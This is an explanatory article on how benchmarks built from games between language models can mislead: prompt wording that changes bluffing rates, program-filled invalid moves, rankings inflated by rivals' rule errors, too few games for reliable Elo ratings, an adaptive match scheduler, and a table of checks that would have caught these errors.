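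These four models' original ratings gave a correlation of −0.98. Nearly all of the models' own answers were valid, but their opponents had distorted the ratings. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew the finding, though the corrected data don't show that the two abilities are unrelated.

The researchers also withdrew their description of Kimi K2's strategy, their division of the models into three types, and their claim that bluffing rates approached the equilibrium. That claim had also relied on the wrong target. They withdrew another result that used the auction to argue that the games measured more than general strategic skill. They could not reproduce its correlations from their own records. The finding that the models bluff at very different rates still holds.

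### The same game in different words

These bluffing rates also depend on how the prompt describes the game. Pechon-Elkins and Chun wrote three descriptions of Strategic Claim with the same payoffs. The original refers to claims, bluffs and challenges, the formal one reads like an academic paper, and the minimal one lists little more than the payoffs. Two models each played ten games against copies of themselves under each description.

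| Description | GPT-4o-mini's bluff rate | Claude Haiku's bluff rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Formal | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Minimal | 0.65 | 0.58 |

GPT-4o-mini looks unusually honest with the original description, but with the formal one it bluffs about as often as an equilibrium player, whose rate is 2/3. The published standard errors of 3 to 5 percentage points are probably a little too small because they treat moves within a game as independent, but the change in GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate is far too large for that to matter.

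The cause of the change is less clear. Pechon-Elkins and Chun name two other differences between the prompts. Only the original uses the word "bluff" and gives an example of one. The other two list the legal claims each round, such as 2 to 6 for a player with a 2, which draws attention to the higher numbers. The original gives the range as 1 to 6 and mentions separately that players can't claim less than they have. Researchers would need to change the word "bluff", the display of legal claims and the style of the description separately to find out which difference matters.

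The first report gave a bluff rate of zero for both models under both new descriptions. The models had answered almost perfectly, but the analysis program looked for their moves in a part of the log that the new prompts had left out. When it found none, it reported zero instead of missing data. The researchers concluded that rewording the game stopped models from bluffing, which was the opposite of what happened with GPT-4o-mini.

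A prompt can also recommend a strategy. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) tell models playing poker to follow an equilibrium-style strategy by default and depart from it only to exploit an opponent's habits. They reason that models might otherwise pursue different goals, such as protecting their chips. This instruction makes the models easier to compare, but a model that rarely adapts to its opponent may just be following the prompt.

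### Winning because other players break the rules

A model can also gain from errors that everyone can see. *MINDGAMES* reports on a 2025 competition in which 944 agents played 29,571 games. Teams could keep improving their agents during the open stage, but not during the final stage that followed. The games included Colonel Blotto, in which two players divide troops among three battlefields; Codenames, a team game about one-word clues; and Secret Mafia, a six-player game similar to Werewolf.

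| Game | Open-stage games with an error | Final-stage games with an error | What followed an invalid move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 16.5% | 8.5% | One retry, then a loss |
| Three-player Prisoner's Dilemma | 0% | 0% | The program recorded cooperation |
| Codenames | 85.4% | 38.6% | An illegal clue ended the game |
| Secret Mafia | 77.9% | 50.3% | One retry for votes, then elimination; the program corrected other moves |

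The program turned invalid answers in the Prisoner's Dilemma into cooperation, so the zeros for that game don't show that every agent followed the rules. Pechon-Elkins and Chun's program turned empty answers into defection. A model that never answered would therefore look completely trusting in the first study and completely selfish in the second.

Errors affected the rankings most in Secret Mafia. The table shows the top three agents in the division for open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters.

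| Team | Games | Games with its own errors | Games with others' errors | Games another player forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLGaming | 130 | 4 | 129 | 61 |
| Tungsten | 132 | 10 | 131 | 63 |
| Odyssean | 106 | 0 | 105 | 46 |

Most of these errors were minor, and the program corrected them. But games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the usual 8 to 12, which left little time to work out who was lying. RLGaming won 95 of its 130 games, and another player forfeited 61 of the 130. In the most extreme case, which the published totals don't rule out, RLGaming won all 61 of those games and only 34 of the other 69.

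The top-ranked agents were much better at following the rules than some of their rivals. The agent in fifth place made errors in 111 of its 132 games. Following the rules is a useful skill, but it doesn't require forming beliefs about the other players, so the ranking is weak evidence of which agent was best at spotting the mafia. The mafia side also won more often than the villagers, so a fair ranking has to balance the roles across agents or report results for each role separately.

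In Codenames, the top three agents each encountered errors by other players in 35% to 52% of their games. The published counts appear to include both teammates' and opponents' errors, even though an opponent's illegal clue wins the agent the game and a teammate's loses it.

*MINDGAMES* suggests a rule of thumb that a high rank mostly reflects surviving other players' failures if more than about 30% of games contain an error and the typical failed game ends before half its expected length. The rule fits the four games in the competition, but the organisers chose the cut-offs after seeing those results, so it needs testing on other games.

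### How many games are enough?

Suppose every answer is valid and two models play each other repeatedly. On the Elo scale, a 50-point gap means that the stronger model should win about 57.2% of the time. Pechon-Elkins and Chun use a general bound on how far an observed win rate can stray from the true one. If *p* is the true rate and *p̂* is the rate observed in *n* games, then

P(|*p̂* − *p*| > *ε*) ≤ 2 exp(−2*nε*²)

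Telling 57.2% from 50% requires an *ε* of 0.072. For the right-hand side to be at most 5%, *n* must be at least ln(40) / (2 × 0.072²), or about 356 games.

Two equally good models would show a gap of 50 points or more in 356 games at most 5% of the time. Even a standard test, which is less conservative than this bound, would detect a real 50-point gap in 356 games only about 78% of the time.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun had each pair of models play only 10 to 18 games of each type. Two equally strong models that play 18 games will finish 13–5 or further apart about one time in ten. Combining a model's results against all its opponents reduces this uncertainty, but the typical uncertainty in a rating was still 40 points (one standard deviation), so a 50-point difference between two models was only weak evidence that one was better.

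Games that involve more luck need more rounds to give a reliable score. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had each pair of models play 40 games of chess but 20,000 hands of poker (10,000 deals, each played from both seats). The poker hands were not independent tests, because the models played in sessions of 100 hands and could see all the earlier hands in the session. One misjudgement about an opponent could therefore affect many hands, so the researchers treated each session as a unit when they calculated the uncertainty.

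### Ratings depend on who plays

Playing more games doesn't correct a rating inflated by weak opponents. In the first stage of the MindGames competition, the organisers kept some weak agents online so that players could always find a match, and some teams raised their ratings by beating these agents repeatedly. For the final stage, the organisers fixed the weak agents' ratings and mostly matched the teams' own entries with one another. This left fewer opponents, and the organisers estimate that stable ratings need more than 15 agents active at a time.

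A model's rating can also change when the model doesn't. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rates 39 models across ten games. GPT-5.5 fell from 311 points to 284 as new models joined, even though the researchers kept the average rating of the 15 unchanged models constant. The order of those 15 models was more stable, with only 2 of the 105 pairs swapping places.

A combined rating also depends on which games it includes. Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 have the three highest ratings, but none has a poker result. A group of AI researchers judged that poker requires the most reasoning about hidden information, whereas half of the ten games hide nothing from the players. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks tenth overall but 27th among the 28 models that played poker.

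### Playing fewer games without losing accuracy

Playing every pair of models equally often wastes games on pairs whose order is already clear. Plomecka and colleagues use a scheduler that moves games to closer matchups:

1. It starts with a target for each pair, usually 20 games in each seating order.
2. It fits ratings to the results so far and estimates its confidence, *q*, that the leading model in each pair is really the stronger one.
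3. If *q* is above 95%, it lowers the target. With an original target *T*, the new one is *T*(1 − *x*³), rounded down, where *x* = 20(*q* − 0.95). A target of 100 games falls to 78 at 98% confidence and to 48 at 99%.
4. It repeats the calculation as results arrive, and raises the target again if its confidence falls.

The researchers played 147,015 games instead of 384,200, and spent $1.44 million instead of $3.81 million. Pairs within 40 Elo points of each other used 96% of their maximum number of games, while pairs at least 500 points apart used 16%.

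To check the method's accuracy, the researchers replayed it on an earlier chess tournament of 6,120 games. The scheduler needed 1,462 of those games and ranked 1.1% of pairs differently from the full tournament, compared with 2.1% when the same number of games was spread evenly. The researchers have checked the method with real games only for chess, which has no hidden information.

The scheduler that matches models against each other can also distort their ratings. In a simulation, the researchers removed each model and let the scheduler add it back. The top three ended 61 to 71 points below their usual ratings. The scheduler had matched them mostly with close rivals in each game, and a single rating can't describe a model that is much stronger in some games than in others.

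The scheduler also had a counting error. In games between two teams of two, it counted each result four times, once for each pair of opponents, so its confidence rose too early. In simulations of the word game, when the scheduler was at least 95% confident in the order of a pair, that order was wrong 1.68% of the time, compared with 0.26% when it counted each game once. The published ratings count each game once, so the error affected how many games the models played but not how the researchers calculated the ratings.

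### Faults in the rules and the program

The rules that players are given can differ from the rules the program applies. In Text-Dixit, a message told both players that they earned a point when the storyteller correctly predicted the guesser's confidence, but only the storyteller received the point. A guesser who believed the message had a reason to report a predictable level of confidence instead of an honest one. In Strategic Claim, the stated rules forbade players from claiming less than their number, but the program allowed it. DeepSeek V3 did so in 3.2% of its moves.

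Generated games are more likely to have such faults because nobody has played them before. Some GENSTRAT rulebooks, for example, left out details. To see how much a single faulty game could matter, Shadarevian and colleagues recalculated their ranking of twelve models 50 times, leaving out a different game each time. In the worst case, 4 of the 66 pairs of models changed order, but the strong, middle and weak groups stayed the same. Rankings based on only 12 randomly chosen games typically had a correlation of 0.94 with the full ranking.

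One bad rulebook therefore can't explain the ranking, but a fault that affects many games still could. GENSTRAT's rulebooks share text, so an unclear sentence about auctions could appear in every game with an auction. Leaving out all of those games at once would be a better test for such a fault.

GENSTRAT's program also replaces unreadable answers, but it uses a random legal move, and it replaced at most 0.33% of any model's moves. At that rate the effect is small, and random moves are less likely than a fixed move to look like a deliberate strategy. The researchers also removed each match that timed out or failed, along with its paired match, in which the models played the same deal with seats swapped. This keeps the luck of the cards even, but it may inflate the score of a model that tends to time out in difficult positions.

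Changes to the software that presents the games and reads the answers can affect ratings more than a new model does. When Plomecka and colleagues updated this software and retested eight models, all eight gained between 21 and 101 points. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, rising from 46 to 147. The 15 models they didn't retest each moved by 27 points or less, so changes in the opponents probably explain only a small part of the larger gains.

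### Checks that would have caught these errors

| Check | Error it would have caught |
|---|---|
| Compare recorded moves with the raw answers, for each model and game | Standard moves counted as Kimi K2's choices |
| Enter a dummy player that never answers | Perfect bids in the auction from a silent model |
| Mark missing data as missing | False bluff rates of zero under the new descriptions |
| Recalculate ratings without the affected games | The correlation of −0.95 |
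| Describe the same game in several ways | GPT-4o-mini's apparent honesty |
| Solve the game as the program runs it | The wrong equilibrium target |
| Report each player's own errors and others' errors beside its rating | Secret Mafia ranks that partly reflected others' failures |
| Fix the ratings of weak practice opponents | Ratings raised by beating the same weak agents |
| Count each team game once | The scheduler's early confidence |
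| Retest unchanged models after a software update | Gains that come from the software instead of the model |

The dummy player is the easiest of these checks to run, because it needs no language model and only a few games. The first check works only if researchers save every raw answer. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had done so, so they could correct their own study. They could not have found the problem from their results tables alone, because a move filled in by the program looked the same there as one chosen by a model.
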